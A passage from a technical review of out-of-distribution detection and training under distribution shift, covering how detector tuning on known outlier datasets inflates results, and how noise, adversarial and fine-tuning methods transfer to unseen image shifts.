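M_ℓ(x) = max_c −(f_ℓ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_c),

where f_ℓ(x) is the vector of features, μ_c is the average vector for class c and Σ is the covariance that all classes share. The covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where source images of one class vary little. A deviation of 2 adds 16 to the squared distance where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 where it is 4.

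None of this requires outliers. They come in when the detector combines the layers into one score,

Σ_ℓ α_ℓ·M_ℓ(x).

In *Igeood* (2022), a logistic regression learns the layer weights α_ℓ from source images labelled 1 and outliers labelled 0. Layers that do not help separate the two get weights near zero.

Combining layers detected many more outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the source and house numbers as the outliers, the last layer alone detected 54.5% of them while accepting 95% of source images. All layers together detected 91.5%, and adding a small change to the pixels, as in ODIN, raised this to 96.4%. But the best layer depends on the outliers. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separated Tiny ImageNet and scene photographs from CIFAR-10 better than the final layer. Weights fitted to those outliers could be wrong for others that differ from the source in content rather than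 in colour or texture.

Lee and colleagues object to tuning ODIN on outliers, because developers often have none beforehand. They report that their detector keeps its performance when they tune it on source data alone.

### A third dataset for the test

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) uses one outlier dataset to fit a detector and a different one to test it. For example, a detector might learn to distinguish CIFAR-10, the source dataset, from handwritten digits, and then be tested on distinguishing CIFAR-10 from pictures of clothing.

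They ran this test on 308 combinations of three datasets and compared the results with those from the usual test on 46 pairs. Source images and outliers were equally common, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. They set each method's threshold using only the source dataset and the first outlier dataset.

An ordinary network trained to separate the source from the first outlier dataset was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a third. The two-dataset test generally overestimated performance most for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the outliers used for fitting. ODIN, which uses two constants and a threshold, performed best overall.

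The 68% partly reflects the choice of measure. Accuracy depends on both the order of the scores and the threshold, so a detector that ranks new outliers well can still lose accuracy because its threshold suits the old ones. AUROC depends only on the order, so it would probably have fallen less.

Even ODIN's accuracy stayed below 80% on the larger and more varied images. Most methods also became much less accurate when the source changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but ten times as many classes, so image size was not the only difficulty. Shafaei and colleagues advise developers to fit detectors to the most varied outliers they can get and to choose a method unlikely to overfit them.

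### The choice of tuning dataset

Later detectors still need tuning, and their results depend on which outliers the developer uses. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned the same detectors separately on several outlier datasets from OpenOOD. The false-positive rates varied enough to sometimes change the detectors' ranking, so a paper could report a different best detector by choosing another tuning dataset.

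Mondal and colleagues propose using some of the source classes as substitute outliers.

1. Remove a random group of classes, for example ten of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and train a new classifier on the rest.
2. Repeat this with other random groups.
3. Choose the detector's constants so that, on average over these classifiers, it best separates the removed classes from the remaining ones.
4. Try different numbers of removed classes, and keep the number that does best on newly drawn samples.
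5. Use the resulting constants with the original classifier, which was trained on all the classes.

They compared this with two other ways of making outliers. One generates images of random noise, and the other makes adversarial images by changing source images slightly to increase the classifier's error. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six test datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the source. The last column uses OpenOOD's designated tuning outliers, which come from Tiny ImageNet.

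| Detector | Constants | Random noise | Adversarial images | Removed source classes | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 80.7% |

KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image, where k is the constant to be tuned. The other four detectors alter the network's activations before computing a score, for example by capping the largest ones. The choice of tuning outliers hardly matters for KNN and ASH, but VRA and PLF, which have more constants, lose about 12 or 13 points when those outliers are noise. This agrees with Shafaei and colleagues' finding about freedom, although a comparison of five detectors can't separate the effect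 of the number of constants from that of other differences between them.

Mondal and colleagues conclude that developers can do without outliers with no appreciable loss in performance. Their results support this on CIFAR-100, but less well on ImageNet. On ImageNet, replacing the designated outliers with removed classes raised PLF's AUROC on near outliers from 76.8% to 78.1% but lowered it on far outliers from 95.3% to 91.9%. Removed ImageNet classes are near outliers, so a detector tuned on them may learn too little about images that differ more. However, the designated tuning outliers for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far test sets, and this overlap may have inflated the results of tuning on designated outliers.

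The method also required 50 additional classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 80 for CIFAR-100 in these experiments. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a lot of computation for large language models.

### Fitting with and without the test dataset

In a preprint, *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of a fitted detector's performance comes from recognizing the outlier dataset it was fitted to. They used 11 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and trained six types of network on CIFAR-100, three times each. The outliers came from five datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

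Each measurement compares two fits. Suppose the source is ImageNet and the test outliers come from Textures, a collection of close-up photographs of surfaces.

- In the usual protocol, the detector is fitted to half of the source validation images and half of Textures.
- In the hold-out protocol, it is fitted to the same source images and half of each of the other four outlier datasets.

Both fits are tested on the other half of the source images and the other half of Textures. Neither fit uses any test images, so the usual protocol passes the normal check against memorizing individual images. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC between the two fits the inflation, and average it over all the outlier datasets.

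They also needed a good detector that involves no fitting to outliers. Their detector, VarRatio, starts with the squared Mahalanobis distances d_c from an image to each class c, and computes

log min_c d_c − log Var_c(d_c).

A source image is usually close to one class and far from the others, so its smallest distance is low and the variance of its distances is high. For example, a source image at distances of 2, 10 and 12 scores −2.2, while an outlier at 8, 10 and 12 scores 1.1. VarRatio has no constants to tune, and on average it did better than ten other detectors on both benchmarks, even though four of those had constants chosen on the test data.

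The next table gives AUROCs for VarRatio and for fits of increasing size. The "13 summary scores" include the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two highest raw scores. The linear fits use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

| What is fitted | ImageNet, usual protocol | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, usual protocol | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
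| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant, tuned on the benchmark's validation outliers | 89.4% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| One constant, tuned on the test dataset | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| 13 summary scores, neural network | 93.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| All features, linear | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |
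| All features, neural network | 99.1% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 74.5% |

Under the usual protocol, a linear fit to all the features using known outliers looks almost perfect on ImageNet and appears to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points. That gain shrinks to 2.5 points when the test dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, holding out the test dataset turns an apparent gain of 13.7 points into a loss of 6.1.

The difference is even larger for a detector with a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of source images, the linear fit accepts 5% of ImageNet outliers under the usual protocol and 35% when the dataset is held out, while VarRatio accepts 42%. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit's rate rises from 26% to 80%, compared with 73% for VarRatio.

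Lee and Kang do not explain why the two benchmarks differ. The ImageNet outliers are all photographs, while those for CIFAR-100 also include handwritten digits, so a rule that fits some of the CIFAR-100 outliers may be less likely to fit the rest. The ImageNet average also combines uneven results. The linear fit lost 15 points on SSB-hard, whose images are closest to the source, and only 3 on OpenImage-O.

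**One constant.** The one-constant detector scores an image by

min_c d_c − α·Var_c(d_c).

When Lee and Kang tuned α on the benchmark's designated validation outliers, the inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Papers in the field normally choose a constant this way, so the practice seems sound for a single number. The check is slightly weakened because the designated dataset is also one of the test datasets on each benchmark.

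Tuning α also helped. With α = 0, the score is the same as that of an existing detector, Mahalanobis++, whose average AUROC is about 2 points lower than the tuned detector's on ImageNet and 1.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. But VarRatio, which uses no outliers, does nearly as well as the tuned detector, so a developer may gain as much from a better formula as from known outliers.

### Inputs that reveal the class

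Changing the input affected the inflation much more than adding parameters did, so the inflation is not ordinary overfitting caused by too many parameters. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as the input and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the AUROC under the usual protocol rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, and the held-out AUROC fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%.

The most informative comparison uses the list of distances from an image to every class, either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. A school bus and a wolf are both outliers for a classifier with classes for cats, dogs and trucks but not buses or wolves. Their distances might look like this.

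| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Sorted distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 12 | 12 | 5 | 5, 12, 12 |
| Wolf | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5, 12, 12 |

Suppose the known outliers are all buses. A detector given the unsorted list can learn to flag images that are unusually close to "truck". This rule also flags some real trucks, but trucks are only a small part of the source data if the classifier has 1,000 classes. The rule does not help detect wolves. A detector given the sorted list cannot learn this rule, because the list does not show which class is nearest. It has to use the fact that the smallest distance is larger than for a typical source image, which is also true of wolves.

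The sorted and unsorted versions contain the same distances, and Lee and Kang fitted both with the same linear method. On ImageNet, the inflation was 3.1 points with sorted distances and 8.3 with unsorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 6.8 and 16.8. The inflation was larger with unsorted distances for all 17 types of classifier.

Sorting the distances makes the reported result less inflated, but it does not necessarily improve detection. On ImageNet, the unsorted distances had the higher held-out AUROC, 90.1% against 88.9%, though Lee and Kang found that this order depends on how they set the ridge penalty. The sorted distances did not beat VarRatio on either benchmark. A developer who wants the best detector should therefore compare held-out results.

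The question-answering error predictor used BERT's five highest probabilities in sorted form, which may be one reason why part of its gain carried over.

### The inflation as a length and an angle

For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derived a formula for the gap between the two protocols. It assumes that source images and outliers form clouds of the same shape in feature space. After a suitable rescaling, both clouds have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let Δ be the vector from the centre of the source cloud to the centre of the test outliers.

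A linear detector scores each image by its position along a unit vector u. The average outlier then scores u·Δ higher than the average source image. This difference, written d′, measures how well the detector separates outliers from source images.

If the test dataset is used for fitting, the best direction is that of Δ itself, and

d′ = ‖Δ‖.

If it is held out, the best available direction is that of Δ̄, the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. If θ is the angle between Δ̄ and Δ, then

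d′ = ‖Δ‖·cos θ.

The gap between the two protocols is therefore

‖Δ‖·(1 − cos θ).

To convert d′ to AUROC, compare a random outlier with a random source image. If the scores follow bell curves, the difference between the two has a mean of d′ and a variance of 2, so the outlier has the higher score with probability

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

Suppose ‖Δ‖ = 3. The cosines in the next table are close to the averages that Lee and Kang measured on ImageNet, which were 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it.

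| Fit | Cosine | Gap in d′ | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the test dataset | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 98.3% |
| To other datasets, class hidden | 0.91 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 97.3% |
| To other datasets, class revealed | 0.42 | 1.74 | 1.26 | 81.4% |

A detector with the same fit to the test dataset can lose 1 point of AUROC or 17 on other outliers, depending only on whether they lie in a similar direction. If their direction were at right angles to the fitted one, the AUROC would be 50%, and if the cosine between the two were negative, it would be below chance, as happened with some of the language-model probes.

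The formula also explains why fits to more features have larger gaps. Adding features makes Δ longer because the outliers can differ from the source in more ways. With random combinations of features as input, the average length of Δ on ImageNet rose from 0.16 for two combinations to 3.55 for the full set, while the cosine rose only from 0.41 to 0.49. For the linear fit to all features, a length of 3.55 and a cosine of 0.49 give AUROCs of about 99.4% and 89.1%, compared with measured values of 98.9% and 91.7%.

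Across 274 combinations of classifier and input, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973, but the measured gap ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the prediction. The formula describes the best possible linear fits, and a ridge-penalized fit to a limited number of images will differ somewhat. The formula applies to neural networks only by analogy.

Lee and Kang suggest that developers can use the formula to tell which fits will be inflated without running the hold-out test. But developers need at least two outlier datasets to measure an angle. With only one, they know the length of its Δ but not the direction of the next dataset's Δ.

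### More outlier datasets in the fit

The held-out results so far come from detectors fitted to four outlier datasets on ImageNet and five on CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang also tried fitting to fewer datasets, averaging the results over every possible choice of datasets. The first row of fits below is closest to the situation of a developer with a single known shift.

| Outlier datasets in the fit | ImageNet, sorted distances | ImageNet, unsorted | CIFAR-100, sorted distances | CIFAR-100, unsorted |
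|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | 84.8% | 76.4% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 87.9% | 78.4% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 89.3% | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 90.1% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| 5 | – | – | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| VarRatio, no fitting | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |

Every detector fitted to one known outlier dataset did worse than VarRatio, by 0.9 to 13.8 points. On ImageNet, the detector fitted using unsorted distances outperformed VarRatio once it had three datasets to fit. On CIFAR-100, no fitted detector in the table matched VarRatio, although detection was still improving when all the available datasets had been used.

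More datasets also brought the fitted direction closer to that of the test outliers, but slowly. On ImageNet, the cosine between the two directions rose from 0.36 with one dataset to 0.44 with four for unsorted distances, while for sorted distances it was already 0.80 with one. Lee and Kang conclude that adding datasets of the kind these benchmarks contain does not correct the misalignment. The improvement on ImageNet suggests that adding them can still be worthwhile, but neither benchmark has enough datasets to show when the gains would stop.

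### Holding out a dataset in practice

A developer with several outlier datasets can run the same test with little work, refitting the detector without retraining the classifier. The developer tests on each dataset in turn, using the others as outliers to fit the detector. For each dataset, the developer should also test a good detector that uses no outliers and compare the results.

The held-out dataset must also be independent of the others. Liang and colleagues' benchmark contains two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one with cropped pictures and one with shrunken ones, and two versions of a scene dataset. Holding out the cropped pictures while fitting to the shrunken ones would test very little, so the developer should hold out both versions together.

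The same applies to settings such as the strength of the ridge penalty. Lee and Kang chose it on further samples of the datasets already used in the fit, which may favour a weak penalty and a detector that follows those datasets too closely. Choosing it by leaving out one of the fitting datasets might improve transfer, but they don't report testing this. They acknowledge that another fitting method could give different results and that a third benchmark would strengthen their conclusions.

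This test is impossible with only one outlier dataset, so the developer should tune at most one constant, or use the dataset only to check a detector that needs no fitting.

Setting the constant from source data alone would avoid the problem. Lee and Kang tried this on CIFAR-100 using Mondal and colleagues' method of removing source classes, but the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio, and the chosen constant varied about tenfold depending on which classes they removed.

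## Training the model itself on one shift

A developer can use error predictors and detectors to identify answers to distrust, but not to correct them. To make the answers more accurate, the developer can train the model itself on labelled examples of the known shift. When Kamath and colleagues did this with 2,000 questions, accuracy on unseen datasets rose by only 2.5 points on average. Most research on such training uses photographs, because adding noise or blur easily creates a new shift without changing the correct label.

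### From one kind of noise to another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, including blur, rotation and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

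Each network outperformed people on the distortion in its training data. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look similar to people. Across the other distortions, training on one sometimes helped slightly with another and sometimes did harm. Two further networks were each trained on every condition except one kind of noise, but their accuracy on the missing noise was still only 11 to 14%, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

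Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported a much better result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, using batches in which half the photographs were clean and half had Gaussian noise, and tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions at five strengths each. They also fine-tuned a network on speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels and is not one of the 15 corruptions.

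The table gives accuracies for some of the corruptions. Brackets mark the one that was also in the training data.

| Test corruption | No noise in training | Speckle noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 55% | (58%) |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 49% | 57% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 32% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 49% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 40% | 43% |
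| Snow | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| Low contrast | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| Average of the 12 corruptions other than noise | 42.3% | about 45% | 47.1% |

Training on speckle noise nearly doubled accuracy on Gaussian noise, the kind of transfer that Geirhos and colleagues had failed to find. Training on Gaussian noise also improved accuracy on some corruptions other than noise, while accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 0.2 points. This is probably because noise hides fine detail, so the network learns to rely on larger features. Pixelation and JPEG compression also damage fine detail. Training on Gaussian noise did not help with fog or low contrast, which affect the whole image.

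The 4.8-point gain on the 12 other corruptions is probably a little too high as a measure of transfer, because Rusak and colleagues chose the noise strength that did best on ImageNet-C, which amounts to tuning on the test shifts. When they varied the strength among the five levels of the benchmark's own Gaussian noise, the gain was 2.9 points. Training on speckle noise, for which they report no search over strengths, gave a gain of a little over 2 points.

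The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- **Strength of the noise.** This is the explanation that Rusak and colleagues give. The salt-and-pepper noise of 2018 replaced up to 95% of the pixels in an image, and their own experiments show that the benefit of Gaussian noise depends on its strength.
- **Starting point.** The 2018 networks learned from scratch. In 2020, training from scratch with noise also gave worse results than fine-tuning a pretrained network.
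- **Clean images.** A network that sees only one kind of noise can rely on features that work only under that noise. Clean photographs in half of each batch make this harder. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2018 networks trained on all conditions but one apparently saw undistorted photographs too.
- **Difficulty of the test.** At the noise levels of the 2018 test, every network without training on that noise was near chance, so a modest improvement might not have shown. ImageNet-C includes mild corruptions.

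Neither study varied all of these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Together, the studies suggest that a developer should start with a model that already works and train it further on a mix of ordinary images and images with moderate noise.

### Measuring how close two corruptions are

If noise training helps with pixelation but not with fog, the similarity between the training and test corruptions may predict how much the training helps. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) presents a way to measure this similarity. An augmentation is a change a program makes to training images, such as rotating them or altering their colours.

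Their measure uses the last hidden layer of a network trained without the augmentations under study. If h(x) is that layer's vector for image x, they describe an alteration t by the average change it causes,

f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

They then draw many random augmentations a from the training scheme and take the distance from the nearest one to the average of the test corruption c,

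d = min_a ‖f(a) − average_c f(c)‖.

They call this the minimal sample distance. It uses the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a network needs few examples of a corruption to learn it. Suppose impulse noise lies at (4, 0) and motion blur at (0, 4). A scheme that uses both equally prepares the network well for either. Its minimal sample distance to each is zero, but its average is at (2, 2), about 2.8 away from each. In their experiment with these two corruptions, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

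To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. An augmentation could help even if it was a different operation from the corruption. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur and helped with it. The measure failed for changes in brightness, perhaps because their effect varies too much from image to image.

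This result casts doubt on gains measured with a single benchmark. Mintun and colleagues therefore made 30 new corruptions and picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on these ten as on ImageNet-C. The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced the error rate.

| Method | What it adds to training | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new corruptions |
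|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | photographs repainted in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | mixtures of common image edits | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | these mixtures and changes inside an image-processing network | 17.1 | 9.4 |

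Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more data, did about as well on the new set as on the old one, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

ANT comes from Rusak and colleagues, so its result is the closest to a second test of their claim about noise. Most of its gain on the new corruptions comes from one of the ten, a type of noise on which the error fell from 69% to 36%. Without that corruption, the average gain would be only 0.6 points. On six of the ten, including a checkerboard pattern that hides parts of the image, ANT did worse than the ordinary network. (The comparison is not exact, because the ANT network also had other training settings.)

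Broad augmentation schemes did better, and Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar augmentations does little harm as long as one similar to the test corruption remains. A developer who knows about one corruption should therefore train on it together with others rather than on it alone.

### Adversarial perturbations

Unlike noise and blur, which occur by accident, an adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes to make a particular model fail. The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model at each training step and then teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. The developer knows the type of attack used in training, but an attacker may choose another.

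Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, studied five types of adversarial perturbation on 100 ImageNet classes. Three of them cap the size of the change δ to the pixel values at a limit ε, but measure that size differently. L∞ attacks use the largest change to any value, max|δ_i|, L2 attacks use √(Σδ_i²), and L1 attacks use Σ|δ_i|. A fourth type limits changes to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to describe an image, and elastic attacks warp the image smoothly by moving its pixels. For each type, they trained networks against several values of ε and tested every network on 32 attacks.

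Training against strong elastic attacks made networks more accurate under those attacks but less accurate under all four other types. A developer who tested only one strength could miss this, or find poor transfer only because the second attack was stronger than the first. Kang and colleagues therefore used attack strengths (ε) ranging from almost harmless to severe for every type.

Other pairs did better. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but higher accuracy against the rest, so it is the better preparation when a developer doesn't know which attacks to expect.

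Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary corruptions. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, a large adversarially trained network was 4.6% accurate on images with fog and 9.3% accurate on images with low contrast, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for an ordinary network of the same size. It was about 3 or 4 points more accurate than the ordinary network on snow and pixelated images. Earlier studies on smaller images had reported that adversarial training helps with corruptions, so the effect may depend on the dataset and the form of training.

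### Refitting only the last layer

A developer with few examples may prefer to change less of the network. An image classifier computes features of the image, such as shapes and textures, and its last layer combines them into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a classifier can compute good features and still classify images badly because its last layer gives those features the wrong weights.

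Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A network can therefore do well by looking at the background. Suppose it computes the score for "waterbird" as

1·bird + 2·background,

where each term is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird. If the developer refits the last layer and the weights become 2 and 0, the same features give a score of 2 and the right answer.

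Real networks can behave similarly to this example. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on images with no mismatched backgrounds. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst accuracy rose to 94%, so the network had learned to recognize the birds.

In deep feature reweighting, the developer trains the network as usual, then discards the last layer. They train a new one on a small set in which all four combinations are equally common, using a penalty that removes unhelpful features. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common the combinations are in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most images.

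The balanced set has the same four combinations of bird and background as the test, so the developer has labelled examples of the waterbirds on land that the network must learn to recognize. The result shows how efficiently a few examples can fix a known problem, but it does not show transfer to an unseen shift.

Two of the paper's other experiments come closer to testing transfer. In the first, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Accuracy also rose for objects on black backgrounds and on paintings, which were absent from the refitting data, though these are still changes of background. In the second, the gain on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic pictures of ImageNet classes, was small even with 45,000 refitting images.

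The second experiment used Stylized ImageNet, whose repainted photographs have misleading textures. The table compares refitting the last layer with training the whole network from scratch.

| Part trained | Training images added or substituted | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Last layer | stylized only | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
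| Last layer | stylized and ordinary | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network | stylized only | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | stylized and ordinary | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

Refitting on stylized images alone made the network less accurate on corrupted images, while refitting on both stylized images and ordinary photographs made it slightly more accurate. Refitting on both kinds achieved most of the improvement that training the whole network gave on artistic pictures, but little of the improvement it gave on corrupted images. The original features probably already described shapes well enough for the artistic pictures, but were too sensitive to noise and blur for any reweighting to correct. These experiments also used over a million stylized images, far more than the developer in this report has.

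Refitting can fail even on the known shift if the model lacks the required features. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tested networks that approximate physical simulations. Updating only the last layer and the normalization settings, 0.05% of the weights, did no better than training a new network from scratch. Freezing the original weights and adding small trainable modules, with 5% as many weights, recovered most of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The developer can therefore leave the original weights unchanged, but may need to build new features from them.

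A last layer fitted without examples of the test shift can also do badly. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler* (2026), networks identified human activities from radar signals. After training on movements towards and away from the radar, the best network reached 47.2% accuracy on sideways movements. Accuracy was 83.6% with ten-shot training on sideways movements.

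### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Developers now usually start from a model that has already learned from millions or billions of varied images. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested what happens when they fine-tune such a model on one shift. Their benchmark has eight datasets that differ from ImageNet in various ways. They fine-tuned a model on one, measured its accuracy on each of the other seven, and subtracted the accuracy before fine-tuning. With A_i(j) for the accuracy on dataset j after fine-tuning on dataset i, the score is

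(1/7)·Σ_{j≠i} [A_i(j) − A_before(j)].

This matches the report's criterion for transfer, with the untouched model as the baseline. The table gives the scores, in percentage points, for a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The last column gives the scores for a model made by averaging the weights of four models, as explained below.

| Fine-tuned on | Whole network | Last layer only | Averaged weights |
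|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | +2.9 | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | −4.0 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic pictures) | +2.8 | +0.8 | +7.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +4.4 | +1.2 | +5.0 |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints) | −2.7 | +0.3 | +2.2 |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | +0.6 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | +0.4 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | +5.9 | +3.2 | +6.7 |
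| Average | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.9 |

Fine-tuning the whole network on one shift improved performance on the others in six of eight cases and reduced it in two. The average gain was 1.3 points, even smaller than for question answering. Each case's result is itself an average over seven test datasets, so a positive result may include losses on some of them.

The largest gain may be partly due to repeated images. ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of ImageNet's validation photographs, and the cartoon and drawing datasets are also altered versions of ImageNet images. A model that learns the label of a photograph with added noise may then recognize the cartoon version of the same photograph. Repeated images cannot be the full explanation, since fine-tuning on cartoons or drawings gained less than a point.

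**Larger pretraining sets.** The same procedure severely damaged the models with the most pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, a model pretrained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned images, had the best average accuracy on the eight datasets, 61.5%. A model pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k averaged 57.8%, and the one in the table above averaged 42.7%. After fine-tuning on a single shift, the LAION-2B model did worse on the other shifts than models that had started with lower average accuracy. Having less room to improve would not by itself make a strong model fall below weaker ones.

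Hwang and colleagues found this collapse in models trained on captions, as CLIP was, but not in models trained on class labels. The collapse grew with the amount of pretraining data, appearing in models pretrained on 400 million LAION images but not in those pretrained on 100 million. It was worst when the fine-tuning dataset was small, as it usually is for a developer with examples of one known shift.

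One explanation is that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes features that the model needs elsewhere. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) measured such changes in models that predict the properties of molecules and materials. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of out-of-distribution examples much more than those of training examples. Training on several tasks together reduced the out-of-distribution change from 6.54 to 1.97 on the paper's distance measure.

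The length of training also matters. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on source data alone, and the model's accuracy on shifted data gradually fell as training continued. A developer who stops training when accuracy on the known data stops rising may therefore stop too late.

**Keeping the original model's abilities.** The averaged model in the table combines the original weights with those of three fine-tuned copies. One copy comes from ordinary fine-tuning. For the second, the training loss penalizes changes to weights that seem important for earlier tasks, and for the third, it penalizes outputs that differ from the original model's. If θ stands for a model's weights, the result is simply

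θ = (θ_original + θ_1 + θ_2 + θ_3) / 4.

This gave a positive score for all eight known shifts, including the two for which ordinary fine-tuning did harm. Averaging works here because all the copies started from the same weights. It adds no computation when the model is in use, though the developer has to fine-tune three copies. For the LAION-2B model, retraining only the last layer worked best, presumably because it leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

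Pretraining has also weakened the older evidence from ImageNet-C. The network that Rusak and colleagues used scored 39.2% on that benchmark, and training with their Gaussian noise raised this to 49.4%. The LAION-2B model scores 63.0% before any fine-tuning on corruptions, although it also has a different architecture. According to *LAION-C* (2025), similar corruptions already occur in web-scale training data, so ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on unfamiliar inputs. The paper's replacement benchmark uses artificial distortions that are rare even on the web.

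A few thousand examples of one shift add little variety to what a model trained on web-scale data has already seen, and careless fine-tuning can remove much of what it learned. The model without fine-tuning is a strong baseline, and developers need to test the fine-tuned model on another shift to learn whether it is better or worse.

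## What the known and unseen shifts must have in common

Training on a known shift has improved performance on some unseen shifts and worsened it on others. A better training method might reduce the harm, but no method can guarantee good results on unseen shifts without assuming something about which shifts will occur.

### Two shifts that the known data cannot tell apart

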